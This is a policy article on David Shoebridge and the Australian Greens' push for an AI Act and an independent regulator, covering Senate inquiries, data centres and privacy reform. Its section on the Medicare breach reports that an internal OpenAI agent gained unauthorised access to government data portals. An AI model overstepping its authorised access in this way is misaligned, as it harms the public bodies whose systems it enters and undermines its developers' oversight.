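# David Shoebridge and the Australian Greens' case for binding AI regulation

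## Who is David Shoebridge, and what did the 2024 Senate inquiry into AI recommend?

David Shoebridge leads the Australian Greens, a left-wing environmental party, and represents New South Wales in the Senate, the upper house of the federal parliament. He is also the party's spokesperson on digital rights and artificial intelligence, and in 2024 he was deputy chair of a Senate inquiry into AI. He wants Australia to govern AI through binding law, with duties that a regulator can enforce. For most of the period since the inquiry, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's Labor government relied on existing laws and voluntary standards instead.

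The Greens' primary vote is about 12 per cent in most opinion polls, according to Michael West's *Greens reveal new leader after former head steps down* (2026), but they hold the balance of power in the Senate. To pass a bill there, Labor needs the votes of either the Greens or the Coalition, the conservative alliance of the Liberal and National parties. That gives the Greens' views on AI more weight than their share of the vote alone would.

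Shoebridge was a lawyer before he entered politics. NSW Parliament's *Mr David Shoebridge* lists arts and law degrees from Sydney University, two years as a judge's associate in the Family Court, nearly five as a solicitor and then seven and a half as a barrister, from March 2003 to September 2010. On 7 September 2010 he filled a vacant Greens seat in the Legislative Council, the upper house of the New South Wales parliament, and he held it until 11 April 2022. He did a great deal of committee work there, including on a select committee, which he joined in March 2020, that examined how technological change was affecting work and workers in the state.

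Shoebridge won a federal Senate seat in 2022. That June the party made him spokesperson for justice, defence and digital rights (Australian Greens, 2022), and he has kept the digital portfolio ever since. According to a copy of his federal parliamentary biography, he added science in May 2023 and gave it up in March 2024, when he took on home affairs and immigration (Pearls and Irritations, *David Shoebridge*, 2024). He added foreign affairs in June 2025 (Australian Greens, *Greens Leader announces portfolios for the 48th Parliament*, 2025). On 7 September 2026 the party named him spokesperson for "Digital Rights and AI", its first dedicated AI spokesperson (Australian Greens, *Greens welcome Vanessa Bleyer to federal team, announce portfolios to defend nature*, 2026). Larissa Waters then stepped down as leader because of ill health, and on 30 September the party chose Shoebridge to replace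 her. He kept the AI portfolio, which still appears in his current party profile (Australian Greens, *David Shoebridge*).

### Australian policy in 2024 and the select committee

Australia had no AI-specific statute when the Senate took up the subject in March 2024, though general laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and workplace safety applied to AI. That January, the federal industry department had conceded that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". McGrath and Reynolds later quoted this line against the government in their *Dissenting report*.

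The government's answer was a set of "guardrails", the Australian name for safety duties on those who develop or deploy AI, such as testing, transparency and human oversight. In September 2024 it released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which companies could ignore without breaking the law. The same month, it proposed mandatory guardrails, which would make such duties legally binding, but only for high-risk AI, meaning uses likely enough to harm people's rights, safety or livelihoods to need special rules. Consultation on the proposal closed at the beginning of October (Pocock, 2024, *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*). The inquiry therefore reported when the voluntary standard was in place but the government had yet to decide on the mandatory guardrails.

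The Senate created the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, a temporary committee to inquire into and report on that one subject, on 26 March 2024. Labor's Tony Sheldon became chair and Shoebridge deputy chair the next day. Labor had two of the six seats, the Coalition had two (James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, whom the final report's membership page mistakenly lists as Labor), and Shoebridge and the independent David Pocock had one each. An interim report in October dealt with AI and elections. The committee moved the final report's due date from 19 September to 26 November so that it could consider how generative AI had affected the United States election, as iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* explained.

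The Coalition had wanted a joint select committee on AI, with members from both houses. In an undated media release, Coalition senator James McGrath complained that Labor and the Greens had voted down his motion for one, and accused them of sticking their heads "in a bucket of sand". He said neither party was open to any inquiry, so the vote most likely came before March 2024, when the Senate set up the committee on which he then sat.

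### The majority's thirteen recommendations

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence made thirteen recommendations in its final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The first three concern regulation in general, and the fourth is to increase support for Australian AI capability. The next six cover work and the creative industries, with three on each. The eleventh and twelfth cover automated decision-making, the use of software to make or largely make decisions about people. The last covers data centres and other AI infrastructure.

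The first recommendation has the largest consequences. The majority asked the government for "dedicated legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI" across the whole economy. It based this on Option 3 in the government's September proposals paper, which was to pass a standalone AI Act rather than a series of amendments to existing laws.

The second recommendation covers how to decide which uses are high-risk under such an Act. The majority wanted a principles-based definition, meaning a general test that a regulator or court could apply to unforeseen uses, along with a non-exhaustive list of uses that would automatically count as high-risk. A use that was not on the list could still meet the test.

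The third recommendation was that this list explicitly include general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. A law about high-risk uses is hard to apply to these models, because the developer does not know in advance whether a model will be used to draft a recipe or screen job applicants. Listing the models themselves would avoid an argument over each application, and it would place duties on the handful of companies that build the models as well as on the many businesses that use them.

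McGrath and Reynolds dissented but did "not necessarily oppose" an AI Act. They wanted it only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not close, and they cited submissions from the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute of Australia and DIGI, an association of digital companies, which pointed to statutes already in place. Their main reason was that an AI Act would "invariably infringe on private sector productivity" at a time when productivity was barely growing. They also thought the list of high-risk uses redundant, because robust enough principles would cover everything on it. That is true if the principles are clear enough, but a company deciding whether to spend money on compliance might reasonably prefer a list.

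The Coalition senators flatly opposed only one of the thirteen recommendations, the fifth, which would have treated AI affecting people's rights at work as high-risk. Elsewhere they were harsher on the government than the Greens were, calling its "complete inaction" on AI policy a disgrace. That charge is somewhat at odds with their wish to keep new law to a minimum. The two positions could be consistent if the senators wanted quick amendments to existing statutes and no new Act, but their dissent does not specify the amendments, and the government later observed that the Coalition had offered no alternative recommendations to respond to.

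Pocock supported all of the chair's recommendations but wanted some of them to go "further, faster". He wanted a bill for mandatory guardrails in the next sitting period and money for a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget. In November 2025 the government announced a version of this centre, the Australian AI Safety Institute, to test models and advise ministers, but it is not a regulator.

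### The Greens' additional comments

Shoebridge signed additional comments for the Australian Greens rather than a dissenting report. Committee members use additional comments to add to a report without formally rejecting it. The Greens praised the "genuine curiosity" of the senators involved, but called it "a little disappointing" that the final report recommends no overarching strategy to bring Australian regulation into line with the UK, Europe, California or other jurisdictions. They argued that by concentrating on high-risk AI, the committee had paid too little attention to everyday uses, many of which are beneficial but all of which carry some risk.

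This is a real objection to any law built on a threshold. Uses below the threshold attract few or no duties, even if millions of people encounter them every day and small errors add up. The majority's third recommendation partly addresses this, because duties on a general-purpose model would reach many of the everyday products that run on it, but not ordinary software built on narrower systems, such as a tool that sets prices.

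The comparison with other jurisdictions is weaker. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, itself sorts AI by risk, with the heaviest duties on high-risk uses and lighter transparency rules for systems such as chatbots. The UK had no general AI statute. Australia could not have matched both, and the Greens did not say which they preferred.

Their first recommendation was that the government begin consultation on a National Strategy on AI. Its purpose would be to develop "sovereign capacity for human-centric AI in Australia", meaning the ability to build and run AI under Australian control and for the benefit of people. It would cover innovation and investment, the transition to an economy and workforce that use AI, and the priority of environmental goals.

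The Greens' four recommendations are mild compared with what Shoebridge has argued since. They include no statute, regulator or penalty, and call for consultation on a strategy, whereas the Labor chair's majority report recommended dedicated legislation. The Greens' proposal on election deepfakes is in the October interim report rather than in these comments. Shoebridge made his own call for an AI Act later, when he became AI spokesperson in September 2026. This does not mean he opposed legislation in 2024, since he did not object to the majority's recommendation and wrote that Australia needed "the right regulatory settings in place and soon".

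Two of those four are narrower. The second concerns contracts in the creative industries, and the third would allow automated decisions without human intervention only where the people affected end up better off.

The government did not reply to the committee until 1 April 2026. By then it had published its own strategy, the National AI Plan, in December 2025, and its response relied on that plan throughout (Australian Government, 2026). It addressed the Greens' first recommendation under the headings of data centres, AI capability and support for workers, but not in the part on safety and regulation. The Greens therefore got a national plan without the broader approach to regulation they had complained was missing. On the majority's call for an AI Act, the government replied that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks.

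### From a data centre roadmap to a moratorium

The Greens' fourth recommendation was the most detailed of their set. Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI models are trained and run, were growing, and so was their consumption of power, water and materials. The Greens argued that building standards for them were unfit for AI and that the rules for development applications did not look ahead to what a centre would consume once it was operating. They asked for a comprehensive roadmap that would:

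- update building standards specifically for data centres;
- ensure that data centres have incentives to use renewable energy;
- maximise the efficiency of code, the recycling of water and the reuse and recycling of hardware;
- require environmental reporting over the whole life cycle of AI data centres, with benchmarks for energy and water use.

Most of this would have allowed rapid construction. The Greens asked for incentives to use renewable power and did not propose to stop any construction. The majority's thirteenth recommendation, for a coordinated approach to the growth of AI infrastructure, was vaguer, and the Coalition senators supported it.

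In its April 2026 response, the government accepted that data centres use substantial amounts of energy and can use a lot of water, noting that conventional cooling can consume tens of millions of litres a year. To address this, it was developing voluntary principles with the states and territories. Projects that matched the principles might get better-coordinated approvals, which gives developers some reason to comply, but those content with the ordinary approval process could ignore them. The government made no commitment on the building standards, life-cycle reporting or benchmarks that the Greens had asked for. It put more weight on investment. Australian data centres attracted US$6.7 billion in 2024, the second-highest figure in the world, and the government argued that having them onshore helps keep jobs, intellectual property and innovation in the country.

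Three months later, the Greens moved from a roadmap to a proposed moratorium. On 17 July 2026, after a speech on AI by Albanese, Senator Sarah Hanson-Young called for a pause on the approval and construction of new hyperscale (very large) data centres until laws were in place to govern their effects on energy, water, the environment and communities. Hanson-Young is the party's environment and communications spokesperson and chairs a Senate inquiry into AI data centres. In the Australian Greens' *Greens call for Moratorium on Data Centre building until High Quality Standards* (2026), she welcomed Albanese's announcement that there would be rules for building data centres, but said that more than 90 were already in the pipeline and that she did not want "a free for all in the meantime". The Australian Greens' petition, *Stop the AI Data Centre Rush*, demands an immediate moratorium on "power-hungry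 AI data centres" without specifying what would end it.

In his own remarks in the July release, Shoebridge discussed an independent regulator and mandatory guardrails but did not mention the moratorium. It was party policy by the time he became leader, however, and is in some tension with the sovereign capacity he had asked for in 2024, since Australian-controlled AI needs computers to run on. A remark he made in September, in a release by the Australian Greens (2026), suggests how he might reply. He said the infrastructure beneath every layer of AI in Australia is already in foreign hands, and that Australians provide "the land, energy and water" while the profits go elsewhere. On that view, more hyperscale centres under foreign control would not bring sovereign capacity any closer. The reply works only if a pause leaves room for centres that Australians own, and Hanson-Young's version,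 which covers all new hyperscale building, makes no such exception.

Evidence about how approvals work in practice has since given the Greens some support. In September 2026 a Senate inquiry heard allegations that the developer of a planned data centre and gas-fired power station in New South Wales had threatened legal action, and that state planning officials had then failed to consult important agencies, according to The Point's *Developer's legal threat saw NSW officials bypass consultation on data centre development*. In November a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry also called for a moratorium on new AI data centre approvals, as reported in Smith (2026), *Inquiry calls for moratorium on new AI data centre approvals*.

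## Why does he want a separate AI Act and an independent regulator?

Shoebridge argues that AI companies will owe Australians enforceable duties only if parliament puts those duties in one statute and empowers an independent regulator to enforce them. The Greens held much of this position before he became their AI spokesperson. During the 2025 federal election campaign, the civil-society group Australians for AI Safety asked the parties about two policies, an AI Safety Institute and an AI Act. The group's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defined the institute as a well-funded, independent body that would test frontier models (the most capable at a given time), research risks and advise government. The Act would place mandatory guardrails and clear liability on those who develop or deploy high-risk and general-purpose AI. Only four parties fully backed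 both policies: the Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia and Trumpet of Patriots. The group gave Labor and the Coalition question marks on its scorecard.

The Greens also proposed a regulator at that election. The Parliamentary Budget Office, which costs parties' promises, describes it as an Independent Regulator of Digital Rights that would start work on 1 July 2026. It would require "Digital Rights Impact Assessments" for AI that can harm the public and establish who is accountable when AI goes wrong. The Australian Greens' *Digital Rights* page also proposes a separate Digital Rights Commissioner.

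Shoebridge later made his own call, in the Australian Greens' *Productivity report fails community and culture by listening only to big business* (2025), dated 6 August, for a standalone AI Act and an AI Safety Commission to "manage and regulate emerging risks". In July 2026 he called for an independent regulator with strong statutory powers, mandatory guardrails, and legislated protections for children, workers and creators. On 7 September 2026 he asked again for an AI Act, and also for a Minister for AI. None of these statements came with a draft bill, and it is unclear from them whether the commission, the digital rights regulator and the independent regulator are one body or several.

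He does not favour every new rule for technology companies. *Greens Senator on why the age ban will be an 'open wound'* (Mitchell, 2025) reports a speech in which he criticised the government for rushing into flawed social media policy while doing almost nothing on AI, where he wanted it to step in.

### Scattered responsibility, and the case for existing law

His first argument, made in September 2026, is that responsibility for AI is spread across government and a jumble of legislation, resulting in an "incoherent and slow response". The government's own documents give this some support. To answer the 2024 Senate inquiry, the industry department consulted 21 other departments and agencies, from the Treasury to the electoral commission, and took more than 16 months to respond.

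The Australian Government draws a different conclusion from the same facts. It argued in its April 2026 response that AI affects every sector, and that existing laws on privacy, online safety, consumer protection, discrimination, workplaces and corporations already cover many of the risks. On this approach, each regulator deals with AI in the field it knows. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, for example, oversees AI in medical device software, and a general AI regulator would have to build that expertise from scratch. Coalition senators McGrath and Reynolds made much the same argument in their 2024 dissent.

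The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, went further in an interim report in August 2025. It wanted AI-specific law only as a last resort, for harms that governments could not handle by adapting existing rules or by writing rules that apply to any technology. It also urged the government to pause work on mandatory guardrails and finish looking for gaps in current law first. The Commission estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade, and feared that poorly designed regulation would put some of that at risk.

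Shoebridge replied that the commission was using "overly optimistic financial projections to dodge proper AI rules", and compared its position to a wish list from Amazon, Google and Apple. His reply disputes the financial estimate but doesn't address the legal argument, which would hold even if the estimate were far too high. A better answer is that many existing laws give people a remedy only after something has gone wrong, a weakness the industry department conceded in January 2024. If that is right, waiting for a complete list of gaps leaves people exposed to harm in the meantime.

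Even with a new Act, privacy, consumer and discrimination law would still apply to AI, and a new regulator would work alongside the existing ones. Whether regulation became more coherent would depend on how the Act divided the work between them, which Shoebridge's statements do not address.

He also said in August 2025 that Australia was becoming "AI's wild west while Europe, Canada and the UK build proper AI laws". He was right only about Europe. The European Union's AI Act had been in force for a year, and its duties on developers of general-purpose models had begun to apply four days before he spoke. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended parliament. In 2024 the UK government had promised legislation on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced any. Canada and the UK did have AI safety institutes, which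 test and advise.

### The digital duty of care as a test

The digital duty of care is a good example of Labor's preference for extending existing laws. It came out of Delia Rickard's independent review of the Online Safety Act, and the Australian Government announced it as a way to make platforms prevent harm proactively. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, the draft scheme would require social media platforms and other online providers to set up systems to identify risks from their services, then take reasonable steps to prevent or reduce serious harms.

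The Greens support the idea and introduced their own version in April 2026. The Australian Greens' *Greens to take on big tech as Government's social media ban fails* (2026) quotes Sarah Hanson-Young accusing the government of dragging its feet. Their bill would also have made algorithmic feeds opt-in.

In September, as the government was about to release its proposal, Shoebridge said he would judge it by whether it dealt with AI chatbots and agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), including the risk that they encourage extremism or dangerous behaviour. Unless it tackled AI, he said, it would "not meet the moment". This is a fair test of Labor's method, because an existing law covers a new technology only if its definitions do. The term "other online providers" could well include a company that offers a chatbot to the public, but that will depend on the statute's wording. According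 to the Australian Greens' *Federal Greens MPs News*, the bill had passed the House of Representatives by 28 October 2026 and was going to a Senate inquiry.

Even a broad definition would leave a gap, because a duty of care protects the people who use a service. It is much harder to apply to an AI system that a company is still testing internally and has no Australian users. A system of this kind caused the most serious Australian incident of 2026.

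### Advice, lobbying and foreign control

Shoebridge's second argument is that advice does not bind anyone. The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 aimed to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. For safety, it relied on existing laws and the new Australian AI Safety Institute. Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor’s National AI Plan mixed* quotes Shoebridge calling the institute "another toothless tiger" and accusing Labor of "abandoning AI guardrails under the guise of a delay". He likened it to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which in his view had also promised much and proved weak.

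Tim Ayres, the industry and science minister, said that the institute would analyse new models as they came out and work with the online safety commissioner, intelligence agencies, police and financial regulators. Ayres and Charlton's announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, promised it the capability to ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law. But according to the April 2026 response, the institute "will not be a regulator". It has A$29.8 million over four years. It can find a fault in a model and tell a regulator, but it needs that regulator to have the legal power to act, and for many faults in a frontier model no Australian regulator clearly had that power.

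The Greens endorsed both an advisory institute and an AI Act in the 2025 scorecard, so Shoebridge is unlikely to object to the institute itself. Labor delivered only the institute. DIGI, whose members include Meta, TikTok and Google, welcomed the plan. Its support is consistent with his complaint that the plan suited the companies, but doesn't show that the plan is unsound.

Shoebridge made the lobbying argument in July 2026, after Anthony Albanese used a speech at the University of Sydney to announce new national standards for AI and an Office of AI inside his own department (Matulionyte, 2026, *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI*). In the Australian Greens' *Greens call for Moratorium on Data Centre building* (2026), Shoebridge called the office "another door inside the PMs office for tech lobbyists to knock on". He also called it a power grab by a prime minister who did not want "another rogue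 Minister with a vision for serious regulation". He was probably referring to Ed Husic, who proposed the mandatory guardrails as industry minister and lost his place in the ministry after the 2025 election.

The day after the speech, the Sydney university UTS (2026) published a commentary that raised the same suspicion. It described the move as a sign of coordination "or, more cynically, a single door for lobbyists". The office was brand new, so both views were predictions about how companies would use it.

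A central office with the prime minister's authority is one remedy for the scattered responsibility that Shoebridge complains of. He can consistently object to both, because he wants to concentrate responsibility in a body that the prime minister does not control. But companies lobby independent regulators too, and a regulator's protection depends on the statute's rules for how its head is appointed and dismissed, where its money comes from and what it must publish.

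His last argument is about foreign control. Australia does not own the leading AI companies or most of the infrastructure they run on. In July he said that the United States, Australia's closest security partner, was home to the companies that posed the biggest security risks. He wants the federal government to press for "Australian owned and controlled" AI. In *The prime minister has opened the right AI debate*, the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, raises the same concern that Australia could supply land, power and water while others keep strategic control. But it proposes a narrower remedy, arguing that sovereignty does not mean building everything at home and that Australia should decide what it must control, what it can share and which dependencies it accepts.

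Foreign ownership of AI companies is a reason for binding law, because a government that neither owns a company nor regulates it at home can still set conditions for doing business in the country. But foreign ownership also limits how demanding the law can be. Olivia Shen, a national security and AI expert quoted in The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026), pointed out that AI firms could more easily abandon a small market like Australia if they decided it was not worth the risk.

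### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

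Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order the emails and text messages that the government tabled in November, which show how slowly news of the breach travelled. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard nine days after OpenAI sent it, and Albanese made the breach public in late September.

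This record supports two of Shoebridge's arguments, that the institute had no right to be told of the breach and that OpenAI had no single regulator to notify. But a reporting rule could not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. Only better monitoring by the company, or outside checks on its monitoring, would have done that.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited to inform people because it wanted more of the facts, but had learned that it was better to tell them "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five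 federal and state government websites. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory incident reporting. That weakens the claim that any binding duty would drive companies away, although reporting is among the least burdensome duties a government could impose.

The joint select committee on AI, led by Labor's Jo Briskey, held the hearing. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) describes a question from the Coalition's Andrew Hastie but none from Shoebridge. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* that neither company would appear before a separate Senate committee the previous week, on 1 October.

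Shoebridge called for an AI Act on 7 September, three days before OpenAI sent its email, so he was not responding to the breach. This helps his case a little, since he had identified the lack of an enforceable law before the incident exposed it, though the harms he listed then were of a different kind.

### The November 2026 plan compared with his

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced legislation for mandatory standards on frontier AI companies, with a new regulator to enforce them. He also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review the government had ordered after the breach. The breach hastened the decision but was not its only cause, since Albanese had already promised national standards in July. In April his government was still defending existing law as the foundation of AI regulation, along with an institute that had no powers. The table compares the plan, mainly as reported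 in Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), with what Shoebridge and the Greens have asked for.

| | Shoebridge and the Greens | The government's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk and general-purpose AI | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Duties | Mandatory guardrails, impact assessments, protections for children, workers and creators | Independent evaluation of models, security controls at every stage, rapid notice of incidents |
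| Penalties | Clear liability, with no amounts | "Significant" penalties, with criminal ones under consideration for egregious breaches |
| Regulator | Independent, with strong statutory powers, outside the prime minister's office | New body under its own legislation, with its independence not yet spelled out |

The Greens and the government differ most over who should be covered. The government's standards would apply to a handful of "frontier" companies, a term it has not yet defined. They would not cover an employer that screens job applicants with an ordinary AI tool, or most of the other everyday uses that the Greens raised in 2024. For those, Labor still relies on existing law and the duty of care.

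The government has arguably been more specific than Shoebridge about duties for the largest developers. He has asked for guardrails in general, whereas the government's plan includes independent evaluation and security controls during development, which bear directly on what went wrong in June. Defence Minister Richard Marles said in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) that outside assessment was needed to manage risk better. In the same report, Albanese called Australia "a first mover", although European duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

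Penalties are the least settled part. Shen suggested that the duty of care, which carries fines of up to A$109.2 million, might serve as a benchmark. European data protection law allows fines of up to four per cent of global revenue, which exceeds the Australian maximum for any company earning over about A$2.7 billion a year. A fixed maximum on the Australian scale would matter little to the biggest developers, while a percentage might make them reconsider staying. Albanese did not say whether the Medicare breach, or OpenAI's delay in reporting it, would have drawn a penalty under the new law. In September he had said that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

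The Greens rejected the plan the same day. In their release, they condemned "total capitulation to vampire AI corporations" and "a toothless regulator", and blamed a process that the prime minister's office had managed. "Toothless" was a fair description of an institute that cannot enforce anything, but it is premature for a regulator that is meant to have significant penalties, at least until the government publishes its powers. The complaint about independence is stronger, because nothing in the announcement shows how independent of ministers the regulator would be.

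The two sides also worry about different dangers. The November plan is largely about powerful models that behave in ways their developers did not intend, and the review behind it recommended that the government consider making companies report "misaligned" behaviour. Some researchers fear that future systems of this kind could escape human control altogether, and Australians for AI Safety lists guarding against catastrophic risks among its aims. Shoebridge's statements of August 2025, July 2026 and September 2026 do not mention loss of control or catastrophe. He bases his case on harm to children, workers and creators, on surveillance, and on the power of American billionaires. Labor's first proposed binding AI duties therefore address a risk he has said little about and leave most of the harms he raises to other laws.

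The government has not yet put the standards into a bill but expects to legislate in 2027. If the Coalition opposes that bill in the Senate, Labor will need the Greens' votes, and Shoebridge can bargain over whom the bill covers and how independent its regulator is.

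## How would he protect people from deepfakes and from the misuse of their data?

The government's planned standards for frontier AI companies leave privacy, automated decisions and deepfakes to other laws. Shoebridge has been more specific on these subjects than on his AI Act, mostly because bills and inquiries have required him to comment on particular rules. His questions about privacy drew international coverage in September 2024, when he asked Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, what data it used to train its AI.

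### What Meta admitted in 2024

On 11 September 2024 Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy policy director, gave evidence to the Senate select committee on AI. Labor's Tony Sheldon, the chair, asked whether Meta had used Australians' posts from as far back as 2007 to build its AI products. She answered "we have not done that" (Evans, 2024, *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts*). Shoebridge challenged her, saying Meta had decided to take the photos and text from every public Facebook or Instagram post since 2007 unless the user had consciously set it to private. When he asked whether that was the reality, Claybaugh replied, "Correct."

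According to Information Age, Meta said in 2023 that it was already training generative AI on public posts. The company later confirmed in writing that the oldest public content it had used dated from 2007, but did not answer when the committee asked about its private messaging services, Messenger and WhatsApp. Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the committee's final report, records a question about whether a user in 2007 could have knowingly agreed to train a technology that was more than a decade away. Claybaugh said she could not "speak to what people did or did not know".

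She told the senators that Meta did not use the accounts of people under 18. Sheldon then asked about public photos of his own children on his account, and she acknowledged that Meta would take those. She could not say whether the company used old posts by adults who had opened their accounts as children.

Users in the European Union could opt out of having their posts used to train Meta's AI, but Australians could not. Claybaugh attributed the difference to European privacy law, whose application to AI training was still in dispute. Brookes reported in *Meta admits scraping Australian users’ posts to train AI* that Meta's representatives confirmed Australians had no blanket opt-out because no Australian law required one. Australians could make their posts private, but Lazzaro (2024) reported in *Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force it to* that this would not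 withdraw anything Meta had already used.

Meta argued that large amounts of data made its tools more flexible and that representative data reduced bias. In *Privacy law calls as Meta admits farming Aussie photos*, Dudley-Nicholson quotes Meta's regional policy head, Simon Milner, who conceded that a 20,000-word privacy policy was onerous but said a compulsory opt-in would be "extremely annoying for most people across the internet". The bias argument has some merit, since a model trained on little Australian material will probably serve Australians worse. But it only justifies collecting a representative sample, which Meta could probably still do if some users opted out.

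The other large companies were no more forthcoming. Amazon confirmed that it used a "limited number" of recordings from Alexa devices in people's homes. When Google was given a list of 28 products and asked which had supplied user data for training, it repeated that it trained only on publicly available data. Amazon, Google and Meta all mentioned robots.txt, a file that website owners can use to tell data-collecting software to stay away. The file is of little use to someone whose photos are on Facebook, because Meta owns the website and controls the file.

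Australian law gave users no right to refuse, as RMIT's *Facebook admits to data scraping Australian accounts, despite previous denials* pointed out. The Privacy Act 1988 generally requires consent only for sensitive information, such as health records. For other personal information, the test is whether an organisation needs it and whether people would reasonably expect the use. Meta relied on its privacy policy and terms of use, which a court might not have accepted. Sheldon said that *if* privacy laws allowed the practice, they needed to change.

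Shoebridge concluded that European laws would have protected Australians too, and Claybaugh agreed that Meta would comply if Australia passed them. He was right about 2024, when Meta had paused the launch of its AI products in Europe. But European law let people refuse without requiring Meta to ask them first, and in May 2025 Meta began training on the public posts of European adults who had not objected.

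### Consent and the right to be forgotten

In an Australian Greens release in August 2025, Shoebridge said that people wanted "to be able to say no" to the use of their personal information in AI training. He also defended a right to be forgotten, which would let people have an organisation delete what it holds about them, against the Productivity Commission's view that such a right would cost too much. A right to say no could be an opt-out, like Europe's, or a rule that companies must get consent first. The two would have very different effects, because most people never change a default setting.

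He detailed his views in additional comments on the government's 2024 privacy bill, where he complained of a "continued fiction" about consent online. A person can legally consent without understanding what they are agreeing to. He cited evidence from the Consumer Policy Research Centre that reading the privacy policies of the sites and apps people use daily would take an average of 14 hours. The centre also found that Australians needed about two minutes per site to manage their privacy, compared with 3.1 seconds in Europe, though the European figure came from a single participant.

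Asking people for more consent will not help much if consent is mostly a fiction, so Shoebridge also wanted a "fair and reasonable" test for what organisations do with personal information. The test would apply even after a person had clicked "I agree". He also wanted the definition of personal information to cover location data, browsing histories and device identifiers.

The 2024 bill did none of this. At a hearing on it, a departmental official, Ms Fitch, said this first round of reform consisted largely of things that "don't directly and significantly impact on regulated entities". Shoebridge called this an extraordinary position and restated it as a refusal to do anything that affected those entities. He overstated what she had said, but the Australian Greens' complaint was fair, because a privacy reform that hardly affects the organisations holding the data cannot protect people much.

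Parliament passed the bill late that year. The *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) includes parts on children's privacy, data security and overseas data flows. According to Information Age's *Australians to gain right to erasure under privacy reforms*, the law also made doxxing (maliciously publishing someone's personal details) a crime and let people sue over privacy breaches, but created no right to erasure. Shoebridge had wanted the doxxing offence moved to a separate bill, partly because the draft did not require intent.

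On 31 August 2026 the government released a draft of the second round of privacy reforms. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said in *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026) that it would stop companies using information "for purposes Australians would never expect". Under the draft, consent would have to be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous. Organisations could generally handle personal information only where that was fair and reasonable, with exceptions such as where a law requires or authorises it. The UTS Human Technology Institute's *Privacy reform welcome but surveillance gaps remain* (2026) welcomed the fair and reasonable test as an answer to "sham consent", noting that 68 per cent of Australians say they have no genuine choice about sharing their information when asked.

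Shoebridge called the draft "a modest step forward". In the Australian Greens' *Privacy laws welcome progress, but let's deal with glasses now* (2026), he praised it for widening the definition of personal information and treating AI inferences as data collection. If a company used AI to infer someone's religion from their meal orders, for example, the law would treat that as collecting the information. He objected that the right to erasure would apply only to platforms with at least A$500 million in revenue or 2.5 million monthly users. The draft also kept the exemptions for small businesses and employee records.

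Under the Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper, *Privacy Reform* (2026), companies would need consent to collect sensitive information or to trade personal information. Training an in-house model on ordinary public posts involves neither, so Meta would often not need consent. It would still have to show that the training was fair and reasonable, and a user who posted a family photo in 2007 would have a good argument that it was not. But the test weighs several factors together, so the outcome would depend on the regulator and the courts.

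Erasure would be harder still. Meta is large enough for the right to apply, but the draft makes an exception where deletion is technically impossible or infeasible. A company can delete a photo from its servers and training data, but removing the photo's influence from an already trained model may mean training the model again, which Meta could argue is infeasible. Shoebridge's August release does not mention the exception, which may matter more for AI than the revenue threshold does.

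He put more emphasis on smart glasses, which can record strangers and use AI to identify them. The Privacy Act binds organisations, so it does not apply to someone wearing the glasses for their own purposes. He wants the law to cover such use, with a 12-month ban on importing covert recording devices in the meantime. Rowland rejected an import ban but called public anxiety about the glasses "indeed valid", and the government is consulting on rules for wearable devices.

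### Automated decisions after Robodebt

The Greens' third recommendation to the 2024 inquiry was that government should automate decisions "without human intervention" only where the people affected would be better off. They based it on public mistrust after Robodebt, a federal scheme that automatically matched tax and welfare records to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reported in 2023 that a royal commission had found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Robodebt was not technically an AI system, as a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* observed, so a rule covering only AI would not have applied to it.

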